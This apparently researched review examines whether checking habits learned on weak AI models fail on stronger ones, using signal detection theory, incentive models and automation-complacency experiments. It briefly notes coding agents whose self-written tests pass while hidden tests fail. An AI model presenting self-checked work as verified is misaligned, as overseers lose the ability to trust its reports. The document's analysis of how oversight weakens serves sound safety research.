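# Supervision habits formed on weak AI models, and whether they fail when models become more capable

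## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

People who use AI systems for serious work usually check the output, and they learn how to check from the mistakes they have seen. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case learns to look up the cases it cites. But models change fast, and so do their mistakes. A recurring worry in AI safety is that checking routines learned from the frequent, obvious errors of weak models will fail on stronger models, whose errors are rarer and harder to see.

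A developer who began using a coding assistant in 2021 or 2022 would have learned to look for invented names and to run everything once to see whether it crashed. OpenAI's Codex was a typical model of the time, and a programmer could often spot its mistakes at a glance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reports that these mistakes included broken syntax and references to functions and variables that did not exist. Codex also struggled with long instructions. When the researchers chained together simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character, each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

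By 2026 the same developer reviews the work of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files, run commands and test its own changes. The code runs, because the agent has already run it, and it passes tests that the agent may have written. Results from *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a piece of software stage by stage, suggest that passing such tests can be weak evidence that the code is correct. Among attempts at the same stage, those that ended with the agent's own tests passing had a 52.9% pass rate on the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 47.9% for those that ended with a failing test. The comparison covers only stages where both outcomes occurred, which probably leaves out the easiest work.

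Human judges are also harder to satisfy than test suites. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers judge AI-written changes that an automated grader had scored as correct. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers can reject a change for its style as well as for a fault, so this figure is not an error rate.

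### The terms

A supervisor is anyone who checks, approves or can stop the work of an AI system. A supervision habit is a learned routine for deciding what to check in that work, how closely to check it, and what counts as a warning sign. The error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the detection rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the supervisor catches. An escaped error is a wrong output that the supervisor doesn't catch.

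When a model's code calls a function that the model invented, the error is usually easy to notice because the program crashes or a test fails. A silent defect causes neither. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes the typical case, in which the code discards an error and keeps running in a degraded state, with no sign of the problem in the output.

A capability jump is the increase in ability that a supervisor faces when a stronger model replaces the one in use. It happens even if progress across the field is smooth. METR tracks that progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In November 2026, METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." put it at about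 3.6 months. At the November pace, the time horizon grows roughly fourfold between models if a developer changes models every seven months, and tenfold if the developer waits a year.

The smooth curve in these figures mostly tracks success that an automatic check can confirm. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents perform substantially worse when graders score the work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

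### Five claims in one

The worry sounds like a single claim, but it is a chain of five:

1. Supervisors form their habits around the errors they have seen.
2. Stronger systems err less often.
3. The errors that remain are harder to see.
4. Habits do not adjust well after the change.
5. More harm escapes as a result.

Supervision habits may not form around the errors people have seen in the past. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), 74% of participants reported quick visual inspection of generated code, 71% syntax checkers and similar tools, 69% running the code, and 64% examining its logic in depth. People used the quicker methods more often. These checks suited early assistants well, but programmers run and skim code from any source. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), which observed programmers working with GitHub's Copilot assistant, found that they cross-checked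 its suggestions as they would any other outside code. Such habits may come mostly from the profession rather than from experience with Codex, the model behind Copilot. To test this properly, researchers would show two groups different errors at the start and then compare how they check identical work.

Stronger models generally make fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks, but supervisors give better models harder work, so the error rate they actually see may fall slowly or not at all. Some old errors also persist on the old tasks. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models prompts from a 2024 study and counted references to software packages that do not exist. In 2024, these made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The five models tested in 2026 ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. Open models have therefore improved a great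 deal and commercial ones only a little, at least when they answer in one attempt without running their code. Developers still have reason to check for invented packages.

The claim that the remaining errors are harder to see could mean that silent defects make up a larger share of errors or that there are more of them. Developers fix what they can detect, so visible failures probably go first, and the share of silent defects then rises even if their number per hundred outputs falls. A stronger version of the claim is that capable models also produce more convincing errors. Testing this requires showing the same reviewers errors from an old model and a new one, giving them the same amount of time for each, and comparing detection rates.

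How much the claim matters depends partly on how quickly people adjust their habits. If detection rates recovered within a week of a new model's arrival, the claim would be true but would hardly matter. Recovery could be slower, because people learn only from the mistakes they discover, and a defect that causes no obvious error may go unnoticed for months or forever.

The first four claims can all be true while the last is false. If a weak system gets 20 outputs in 100 wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors, four get through. If its successor gets two in 100 wrong and the supervisor catches only 30% of them, fewer than two get through. The work has become safer even though the supervisor has become much worse at catching errors. For harm to increase, something else has to grow, such as the volume of work, the damage each error does, or the supervisor's willingness to let the system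 act without asking.

The claim also depends on what the harm is compared with. It could mean that keeping old supervision habits leads to more harm after an upgrade than before it. This is hard to show, because better models may often do no more harm than the weaker ones did. It could also mean that keeping the old habits leads to more harm than adapting them would. This is a much weaker claim, but more useful to anyone deciding how to organise review. Writers on the subject tend to switch between the two without saying so.

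### Looking for the wrong signs and looking less

A supervisor's detection rate can fall after a capability jump for two reasons. One is stale cues, which are warning signs learned from an earlier system that no longer indicate the current system's errors. For example, a developer may spend forty minutes confirming that every function exists and miss that the agent misread the specification. The other is relaxed attention, which is less checking, or a higher threshold for suspicion, after a long run of correct work. A developer might skim the agent's summary and approve the change, missing a fault that a proper reading would have exposed.

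Relaxed attention can develop even in newcomers who have only used the strong model, and it should get worse as the model's clean record grows. Stale cues should hurt veterans of the old system more than newcomers, especially just after the switch. Experience with a bad system may even protect against relaxed attention for a while, since people who have had bad experiences with an assistant often stay wary. Comparing veterans with newcomers on the same strong model, and recording how long each spends on a check and where they look, would help greatly to distinguish relaxed attention from stale cues.

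In practice they can reinforce each other. A reviewer who checks only for invented functions, and never finds one, sees a clean record even while defects that raise no error get through.

The remedies differ as well. Reviewers who rely on stale cues need information, such as a current list of the new model's typical faults with examples, but that does little for someone who has stopped reading. Relaxed attention needs a remedy that makes people look more, such as planting known errors in the work or shortening turns at reviewing, though extra checking helps little if people look in the wrong places. People may also form a habit of checking one kind of thing but not another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action without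 close review.

Relaxed attention overlaps with two older terms from research on automation. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, as when a developer never opens the files an agent changed. Checking a better system less can be sensible, so relaxed attention becomes complacency only when it goes too far. Automation bias means accepting wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A developer shows automation bias by opening the files, seeing something odd, and letting it go because the agent's summary listed no problems. This can happen on the first day, before the agent has any record of good work.

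*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do for most developers. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling developers to check more carefully may not be enough.

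### Two early statements of the worry

Engineers ran into these problems long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of process plants and aircraft cockpits automated tasks because they thought the human operator was unreliable, then asked the same operator to monitor the automation. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

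Besides relaxed attention, Bainbridge described how automation can hide failures. An automatic controller corrects for a drifting variable, so operators don't see the drift until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which is nearly the opposite of what the code described in *AIRA* does. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

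The paper covers only part of the present claim. Its operators watched one system over a long period, so it is of little help on what happens when a much better system takes over and the old warning signs go out of date. Much of it concerns a separate problem, which is that operators who no longer run the plant by hand forget how. Writers on AI have mostly taken up this problem of lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that each jump in capability demands more skill from the overseer while removing the practice needed to develop it. Both may well be right, but a reviewer who has lost skill can look hard in the right place and still not recognise the fault. Neither a new list of warning signs nor closer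 attention will fix that.

The second statement comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's 2023 account of the model's risks and how they were tested. It says that hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical statements, "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". The reasoning was that people test a model on subjects they know, find it accurate, and then trust it on subjects they do not know. GPT-4 was itself more truthful than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal tests. It scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false claims about the world in general, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text it had been given.

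The remark was about a model that many stronger ones have since replaced. The Codex paper had already warned in 2021 that automation bias might become harder to guard against as capabilities improved, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argued that errors get harder to detect as outputs become more convincing. All three passages are predictions, and repetition does not make them better supported. None of them compares supervisors' error-detection rates on a weaker model with those on a stronger one.

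### Where evidence could come from

The cleanest test would follow the same supervisors from a weak model to a strong one, compare them with a group that had used only the strong one, and count every error that got through. Most of the available evidence covers only part of this. Theory can show when a fall in detection rates outweighs a fall in error rates. Laboratory studies of people watching reliable machines mainly provide evidence about relaxed attention. Experiments that change a machine's reliability partway through are closer to a jump in capability, but they usually involve simple tasks and short sessions. Studies of people checking AI answers and code use realistic material but rarely follow anyone across a change of model. Usage records follow people over time and show how often they step in, but seldom show what they missed. Safety testers, who search each new model for faults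 before release, face the same problem as a profession, since tests designed around one generation's failures may not find the next one's. Trials of countermeasures can also help identify the cause. If planting known errors restores detection and a list of new warning signs does not, relaxed attention was probably the larger problem.

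## Why checking weakens when errors are rare: the theory

A supervisor who never gets bored and weighs every consequence correctly will still tend to miss a larger share of errors once errors become rare. This prediction comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is unclear. In a typical experiment, a listener tries to tell whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. Reviewing an AI system's work is similar, because correct work can look odd and wrong work can look fine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring in these terms, as a search for cues that something is wrong, where people's prior beliefs and the consequences they expect from a mistake affect how they interpret what they find.

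Economists reach a similar conclusion from the fact that checking takes effort and somebody has to pay for it. Both arguments hold even if the supervisor is careful.

### The threshold for suspicion

Suppose a single number can represent how wrong an output looks to the supervisor. The numbers for correct outputs form one bell curve, and those for wrong outputs form another that overlaps it. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width. If the average for correct outputs is set at zero and the scale is in standard deviations, the average for wrong outputs is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the supervisor can tell the two apart. If d′ is 2, a typical wrong output looks more suspicious than about 98% of correct ones. If d′ is 1, the figure is about 84%, and if d′ is 0, the supervisor can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

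The supervisor flags any output that seems wrong enough to exceed some threshold, λ. A low threshold catches most errors but also causes many false alarms, and raising it reduces the false alarms but lets more errors through. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that nobody can reduce misses without causing more false alarms unless the evidence improves. The best threshold therefore depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

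Let p be the error rate. Flagging an output pays when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. This happens once the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) apply this kind of rule to people working with automated classifiers. A fuller version of the rule assigns a separate payoff to each of the four possible outcomes.

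With two bell curves of equal width, an impression x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from wrong work as from correct work. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold, and the detection rate follows from it:

λ = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

detection rate = Φ(d′ − λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The supervisor mistakenly flags a share Φ(−λ) of correct work.

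When errors become rarer, β and the threshold both rise. An odd-looking function is probably a mistake if a bad assistant wrote it, but probably fine if a very good one did. The formula divides ln β by d′, so the error rate affects the threshold more when the evidence is weak, because a supervisor who can barely tell good work from bad has to rely mostly on how common errors are.

Relaxed attention and stale cues correspond roughly to the two quantities in this model. Relaxed attention raises λ, although skimming can also lower d′, because a quick look yields less evidence. Stale cues lower d′ because a supervisor who looks for the old signs can barely tell wrong work from right, even though the new system's errors may be plain to someone who knows what to look for.

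### A worked example

Suppose a false alarm wastes half an hour of a developer's time and a missed error takes ten hours to repair, so a miss is 20 times as bad. The weak system gets 20% of its outputs wrong, and its errors are obvious (d′ = 2). Then β is (0.8/0.2)/20 = 0.2, and λ is 1 + (ln 0.2)/2, or about 0.20. The detection rate is Φ(1.80), about 96%. The table repeats the calculation for a system that gets 1% of its outputs wrong, first with equally obvious errors and then with subtler ones (d′ = 1). In the last row, the supervisor keeps the threshold that suited the weak system.

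| Errors | Error rate | d′ | Threshold λ | Errors caught | Correct work flagged | Escaped errors per 100 outputs | Hours lost per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, obvious | 20% | 2 | 0.20 | 96% | 42% | 0.7 | 24 |
| Rare, obvious | 1% | 2 | 1.80 | 58% | 4% | 0.4 | 6 |
| Rare, subtle | 1% | 1 | 2.10 | 14% | 2% | 0.9 | 10 |
| Rare, subtle, old threshold | 1% | 1 | 0.20 | 79% | 42% | 0.2 | 23 |

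Slightly more errors escape from the system that makes a twentieth as many, 0.9 per 100 outputs compared with 0.7. A better system can therefore lead to more escaped errors even with a sensible supervisor, but escaped errors can never exceed the errors the system makes. If the stronger system got only 0.5% of its outputs wrong, fewer errors would escape from it than from the weak one even if nobody checked the stronger system's outputs. At a 1% error rate, more errors escape from the stronger system only if d′ falls below about 1.3. These values of d′ are illustrative, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

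Detection collapses here when errors are both rare and subtle. Subtlety alone does not lower the detection rate. If errors were subtle (d′ = 1) but frequent (20%), the best threshold would catch 98% of them, because the supervisor would distrust nearly everything and flag 87% of correct work too. Rarity alone can slightly raise the number of escaped errors. With d′ still at 2, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises escaped errors from 0.7 to 0.8 per 100 outputs, before further reductions in the error rate bring them down.

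The last row does not fit well with the idea that old habits are the problem. A supervisor who stayed as suspicious as before would still catch 79% of the rare, subtle errors, far more than one who adjusted. But they would also flag 42% of correct work and investigate about 53 false alarms for each error found, compared with fewer than two on the weak system. Checking would take 23 hours per 100 outputs instead of 10. Few people would keep this up, and they would be right to stop given the extra time and false alarms.

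So a falling detection rate is not enough to show complacency. A researcher would also need to know the consequences of each kind of mistake and the quality of the evidence. People also may not follow the formula. Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect by meta-analysis. But Lynn and colleagues note that people don't easily adjust their thresholds when payoffs change. A supervisor might therefore respond strongly to how rare errors are and weakly to how much damage they do.

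### When a check is worth making

The table leaves out the time it takes to read the output in the first place. Including it gives a simple inspection rule, which is to check only if

p × detection rate × loss from an escaped error > cost of checking

Suppose a developer's check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error adds ten hours of work. The break-even error rate is 0.25/(0.8 × 10), or about 3.1%. Below that rate, the developer saves time on average by accepting the work unread. If the errors become subtler and the same check catches only 30% of them, the break-even rate rises to 8.3%. A fall in the detection rate is therefore a reason to check less, unless the developer can find a better way to check.

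For the supervisor in the table, who also loses time to false alarms, checking an output from the weak system is worth up to 106 minutes of reading. Checking one from the strong system is worth up to a little over two minutes if the errors are obvious, and up to 17 seconds if they are subtle.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this trade-off for a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. More effort spent checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In their version, the value of catching an error is less than the full loss from missing it, because the worker then has to redo the task and may fail at it.

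With the model's default numbers, consider a worker halfway along its scale of speed, with a checking skill of 1. If the AI fails 35% of the time, the worker's best choice is to check hard enough to catch about 58% of its errors. If the AI fails 10% of the time, this drops to 21%, and below a failure rate of about 6% the worker stops checking altogether. The employer loses more from a failure and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so it would want the worker to keep checking until the failure rate fell below 1%. Uncaught errors still fall as the AI improves, from about 15 per 100 tasks at a 35% failure rate to 8 at 10% and 6 at about 6%. In the model, errors don't become subtler as the AI improves, and without that change the better system remains the safer one.

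The changes can also be sudden. In this model, the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing, so a small difference in ability can move someone from doing a whole job by hand to handing it over, sometimes with no check. Huang and colleagues stress that this can happen without any bias or mistaken belief.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) adds a third choice, which is to ignore the AI's output. Checking is better than ignoring when the chance that the output is right, times its value, exceeds the effort of checking. It is better than trusting when the chance that the output is wrong, times the damage, exceeds that effort. If a right answer is worth ten hours, a wrong one wastes ten, and a check takes one, then checking is best for any system that is right between 10% and 90% of the time. If a check takes five hours or more, it is never strictly the best choice. People would ignore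 the system until it was right half the time and then start trusting it, without a period of checking in between. Supervisors whose checks take that long may have no checking habits to carry over to a stronger model.

### Paying someone to keep looking

The developer in these examples suffers the consequences of missed errors, but many reviewers are employees whose employers suffer them instead. An employer can often see, at least eventually, whether the final output was right, but cannot easily see how carefully anyone read it. The employer could pay reviewers for accuracy, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes very expensive as the AI improves.

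Suppose a reviewer earns a reward R for each correct output. An unchecked output is correct with probability 1 − p. A check that catches a share q of errors raises this to 1 − p + pq, so it adds Rpq to the reviewer's expected reward. If c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as R, the reviewer will check only if R is at least c/(pq).

If checking an output costs the reviewer $2 in effort and catches 80% of errors, the reward must be at least $12.50 per correct output when the AI errs 20% of the time. At a 1% error rate it must be $250, and at 0.1% it must be $2,500. Nearly every output is correct, so the employer pays the reward nearly every time. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer catches one error in every 125 outputs, so each catch costs the employer about $31,000. If the employer could observe the effort and pay for it directly, each catch would cost $250.

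Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. When pay depends linearly on accuracy, even if only a random sample of tasks is rewarded, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate contracts, such as a large prize for a high overall score, might do better, but the payment must still grow without limit as p approaches zero. For these contracts, the lower bound for a risk-neutral reviewer grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Going from a 20% error rate to a 1% error rate multiplies the linear bound by 20 and the logarithmic bound by about 2.9. Judging by these bounds, the paradox is much milder if employers can use more elaborate contracts.

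It also depends on the assumption that payments can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $250 for each escaped error, the incentive to check would be the same as with the $250 reward, and a reviewer who checked would lose only about 50 cents per output on average. Professional liability and the threat of dismissal work somewhat like fines, but both require someone to discover the error and trace it to the reviewer, which is hard with silent defects.

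Firms may also decide not to pay for vigilance. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect rational managers to limit or delay the use of better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI entirely can be sensible. The contracting paradox concerns the price of vigilance, and a high price doesn't mean that total harm has increased.

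Before the idea had its name, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* modelled how a more accurate AI reduces people's incentive to make an effort, so that they can get worse results with a better algorithm. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a framework by the economist Susan Athey in which a firm may do better by leaving decisions to people, even when the AI would decide better, because having the authority motivates them to pay attention.

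Paying people to check an AI's work costs much less when its errors are predictable. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and all its errors are in one recognisable tenth of its tasks. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so the necessary reward falls from $250 to $25, and the employer has to offer it on only a tenth of the outputs. The total for 100 outputs drops from about $25,000 to about $250. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others over systems that are uniformly reliable. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting the AI's work. A supervisor whose cues are out of date lacks this knowledge. Employers could also plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them, as Yin and colleagues propose,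 so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

### How little a clean record proves

All of these rules use the error rate, which a supervisor usually has to estimate from experience. By an approximation called the rule of three, if a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

If the true error rate is π, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. After 100 correct outputs, the error rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct outputs in a row.

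Drug researchers use the rule when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the search was before interpreting a zero. The same caution applies when a supervisor who misses some errors reports none. Finding no errors in 300 reviews puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of errors the supervisor would catch, which is p times the detection rate. If the detection rate is 14%, as for the rare, subtle errors in the table, the true error rate could be as high as 7%. If the true rate is 1%, the same supervisor has an 87% chance of finding no errors in 100 outputs.

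The drop in detection can compound if the supervisor treats the rate of errors found as the true error rate and resets the threshold accordingly. When errors are rare but obvious, the detection rate falls from 58% and settles near 39%. When they are rare and subtle, the supervisor finds 0.14 errors per 100 outputs, concludes that errors are seven times rarer than they are, and raises the threshold so far that the detection rate falls from 14% to about 0.1%. In this simple model, detection falls by a much larger proportion when errors are subtle, because the supervisor misses most of them and leaves them out of the estimate.

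A clean record may still be enough to justify dropping a check when errors waste little time. In the earlier example, a 15-minute check catches 80% of errors, and each escaped error wastes ten hours. The check takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 3.1%, and about 120 clean reviews are enough to put the upper bound on the error rate there. Dropping the check after a few hundred clean reviews is therefore reasonable. It would be reckless if each escaped error wasted a thousand hours, because reaching the corresponding bound would take about 12,000 clean reviews.

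Whatever the number, it applies to one model on one kind of work. Supervisors have to start again from zero when they switch to a new model or give the old one harder tasks. Because new models come out every few months, many supervisors will never collect 3,000 outputs from the same system, let alone review them properly.

Longer outputs also need more checks. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly two false claims, and assumes that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. To be 80% sure that a document is sound after it passes, the reviewer has to check 5 claims if it contains 10, but 40 if it contains 80. To be 90% sure, they have to check 7 and 53 respectively. Stronger systems tend to take on longer work, so a habit of checking five claims per output would protect less with each upgrade even if the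 number of errors stayed the same.

### Where the assumptions matter

The inspection rule and the contracting paradox assume the error rate is known. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who may misjudge it. The worker has limited capacity and must divide it between doing each project well and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always improves total performance, because the worker can safely spend less effort on each project. If the worker overestimates the AI, the worker cuts effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes total performance worse. If the worker underestimates the AI, performance still improves as the AI gets better, but more slowly.

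That asymmetry counts against one version of the worry about old habits. People who learned on a weak system and haven't caught up will probably underestimate its successor, which in this model wastes effort but does not reverse the gains. The danger comes from overestimating the system, perhaps after a long run without errors, and experience may not correct that mistake. Qi and Wang cite work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, who show analytically that supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, because they are biased in what they verify and explore too little. Qi and Wang's model does not address stale cues, because its worker misjudges only how capable the AI is.

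Most of the calculations above also treat errors as independent, but real models repeat their mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this can change which outputs are best to check. In its model, several AI workers vote on an answer, and a verifier checks some of the results. Each worker normally errs 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases a shared failure raises this to 90%. Without shared failures, checking the closest votes works very well, since disagreement usually indicates trouble. With shared failures and about a quarter of cases checked, this method left 9.98% of answers wrong, while checking the same number at random left 9.41%. Unanimous answers were wrong 24% of the time, and the best policy checked them first.

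The verifier can also share the failure. In a milder version, where the shared failure raised each worker's error rate to 80%, checking every answer with a verifier that was always wrong in those cases left 11.80% of answers wrong, compared with 11.57% without checking. Shared failures also weaken the rule of three, because a supervisor may learn little more from 300 similar tasks than from a handful.

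The worked example also assumes that every missed error does the same harm. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times, a supervisor using the best threshold would catch 70% of the rare, subtle errors instead of 14%, while flagging 31% of correct work. A supervisor who gives a stronger system more important jobs should therefore become more suspicious of each output, or at least relax much less than the falling error rate alone would justify. This only works if people can tell which outputs could do serious damage before they decide how closely to check them.

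The simple pay calculation leaves out professional pride, whose effect depends on what people take pride in. If reviewers enjoy catching errors, the enjoyment comes less often as errors get rarer, just like the financial reward. But if they take pride in reviewing properly, whether or not they find anything, the motive doesn't depend on the error rate, and it makes checking less of a burden at every level of AI ability. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true of many workplaces, but the pay calculation can't establish it because it doesn't include pride.

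Conscientious people may also become a smaller share of the people doing the checking. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models scientific peer review, where reviewers can decline a paper, review it properly, or accept it and let an AI do most of the work. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious people who used to decline begin to accept. These new reviewers enlarge the pool and lower its average effort.

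The threshold formula and the inspection rule also hold the supervisor's skill fixed, although skill needs practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. In this account, people learn from the AI's failures and forget between them, so the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases they must work themselves to stay equally good. If learning and forgetting happen at the same rate, the share is 83% when the AI fails 20% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The effect is weaker if people also learn from checking correct work, but it disappears only if they learn as much from that as from diagnosing a failure. Without enough practice, the supervisor's d′ in the earlier model would fall over time even if the AI's errors became no subtler, and a supervisor who kept the same threshold would gradually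 catch fewer of them.

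## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

Much of the laboratory evidence on how people watch reliable machines comes from aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents, included complacency as a category. Its coding manual defined this as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Analysts applied the label after something had gone wrong, so the reports could not show whether reliable automation made people more likely to miss its failures. Psychologists used simulators to test this.

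### Backing up an imperfect engine monitor

The best-known result comes from two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people used a PC-based flight simulation. Participants simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the aircraft's fuel, and backed up an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges.

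*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the third job in an earlier study of 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the drift, switched on a red light and fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. A correct response immediately returned the pointer to the centre. If the participant missed the fault, the computer corrected it anyway. Participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but the researchers also told them to focus on the other two jobs.

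For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in each ten minutes (88%) or nine (56%, though some later accounts give 52%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the 1993 experiments, people detected about 33% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it alternated. This difference appeared within about the first 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only job, people caught nearly every fault whether the reliability varied or not, so the drifting pointers were not hard to see.

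To explain the gap, Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", an attitude that a person forms when first using a device and that similar later encounters reinforce. Routine, repetition and very high or low workloads encourage it. On this account, people have reason to revise their first impression of a machine only if its behavior varies. The experiment varied the machine's consistency rather than people's first impressions, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

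When the automation's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes monitored it about as badly as people whose automation missed two. The 1992 experiment had only 24 people in four conditions, so it could have detected only a large difference. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt the assumption that weak systems teach people to be vigilant. Seven failures in ten minutes gave people many chances to learn that the automation was unreliable, but a participant who missed a failure saw the gauge return to normal and may never have known about it.

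Later studies did find the expected difference between more and less reliable automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots in a similar simulation and found that constant, high reliability increased complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who monitored without automation.

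If people caught the average 33% of the faults missed by each constant-reliability system, about 4.7 faults escaped both machine and person every ten minutes with the 56% system, and 1.3 with the 88% system. On that assumption, the 88% system was safer because it missed fewer faults and people caught the same share of them. The alternating system caught 72% of faults on average, but only 0.8 escaped both machine and person every ten minutes. A less reliable machine can therefore result in fewer undetected faults than a more reliable one, at least when its reliability is also less predictable.

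### A single failure

Two failures every ten minutes is still a lot for a machine that people would call reliable. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) lowered the rate to one failure in a 30-minute session. People doing all three flight jobs were worse at detecting the automation's failure than at detecting engine faults when they had no automation to help. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

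People who only had to monitor the engine did equally well early and late. But a third group, who did only a simple visual vigilance task, also got worse with time. Freeing reviewers from other work may therefore not be enough to prevent this decline if the reviewing is dull.

In Bailey's (2004) *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures. One of the dissertation's two studies tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience, and was also worse when the displays took more mental effort to interpret. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, report the same pattern.

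This is some of the most direct laboratory evidence for relaxed attention, because people detected failures less often as they gained experience with a reliable system. Bailey also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but the reverse is also possible, since someone who misses failures will think the system is more reliable.

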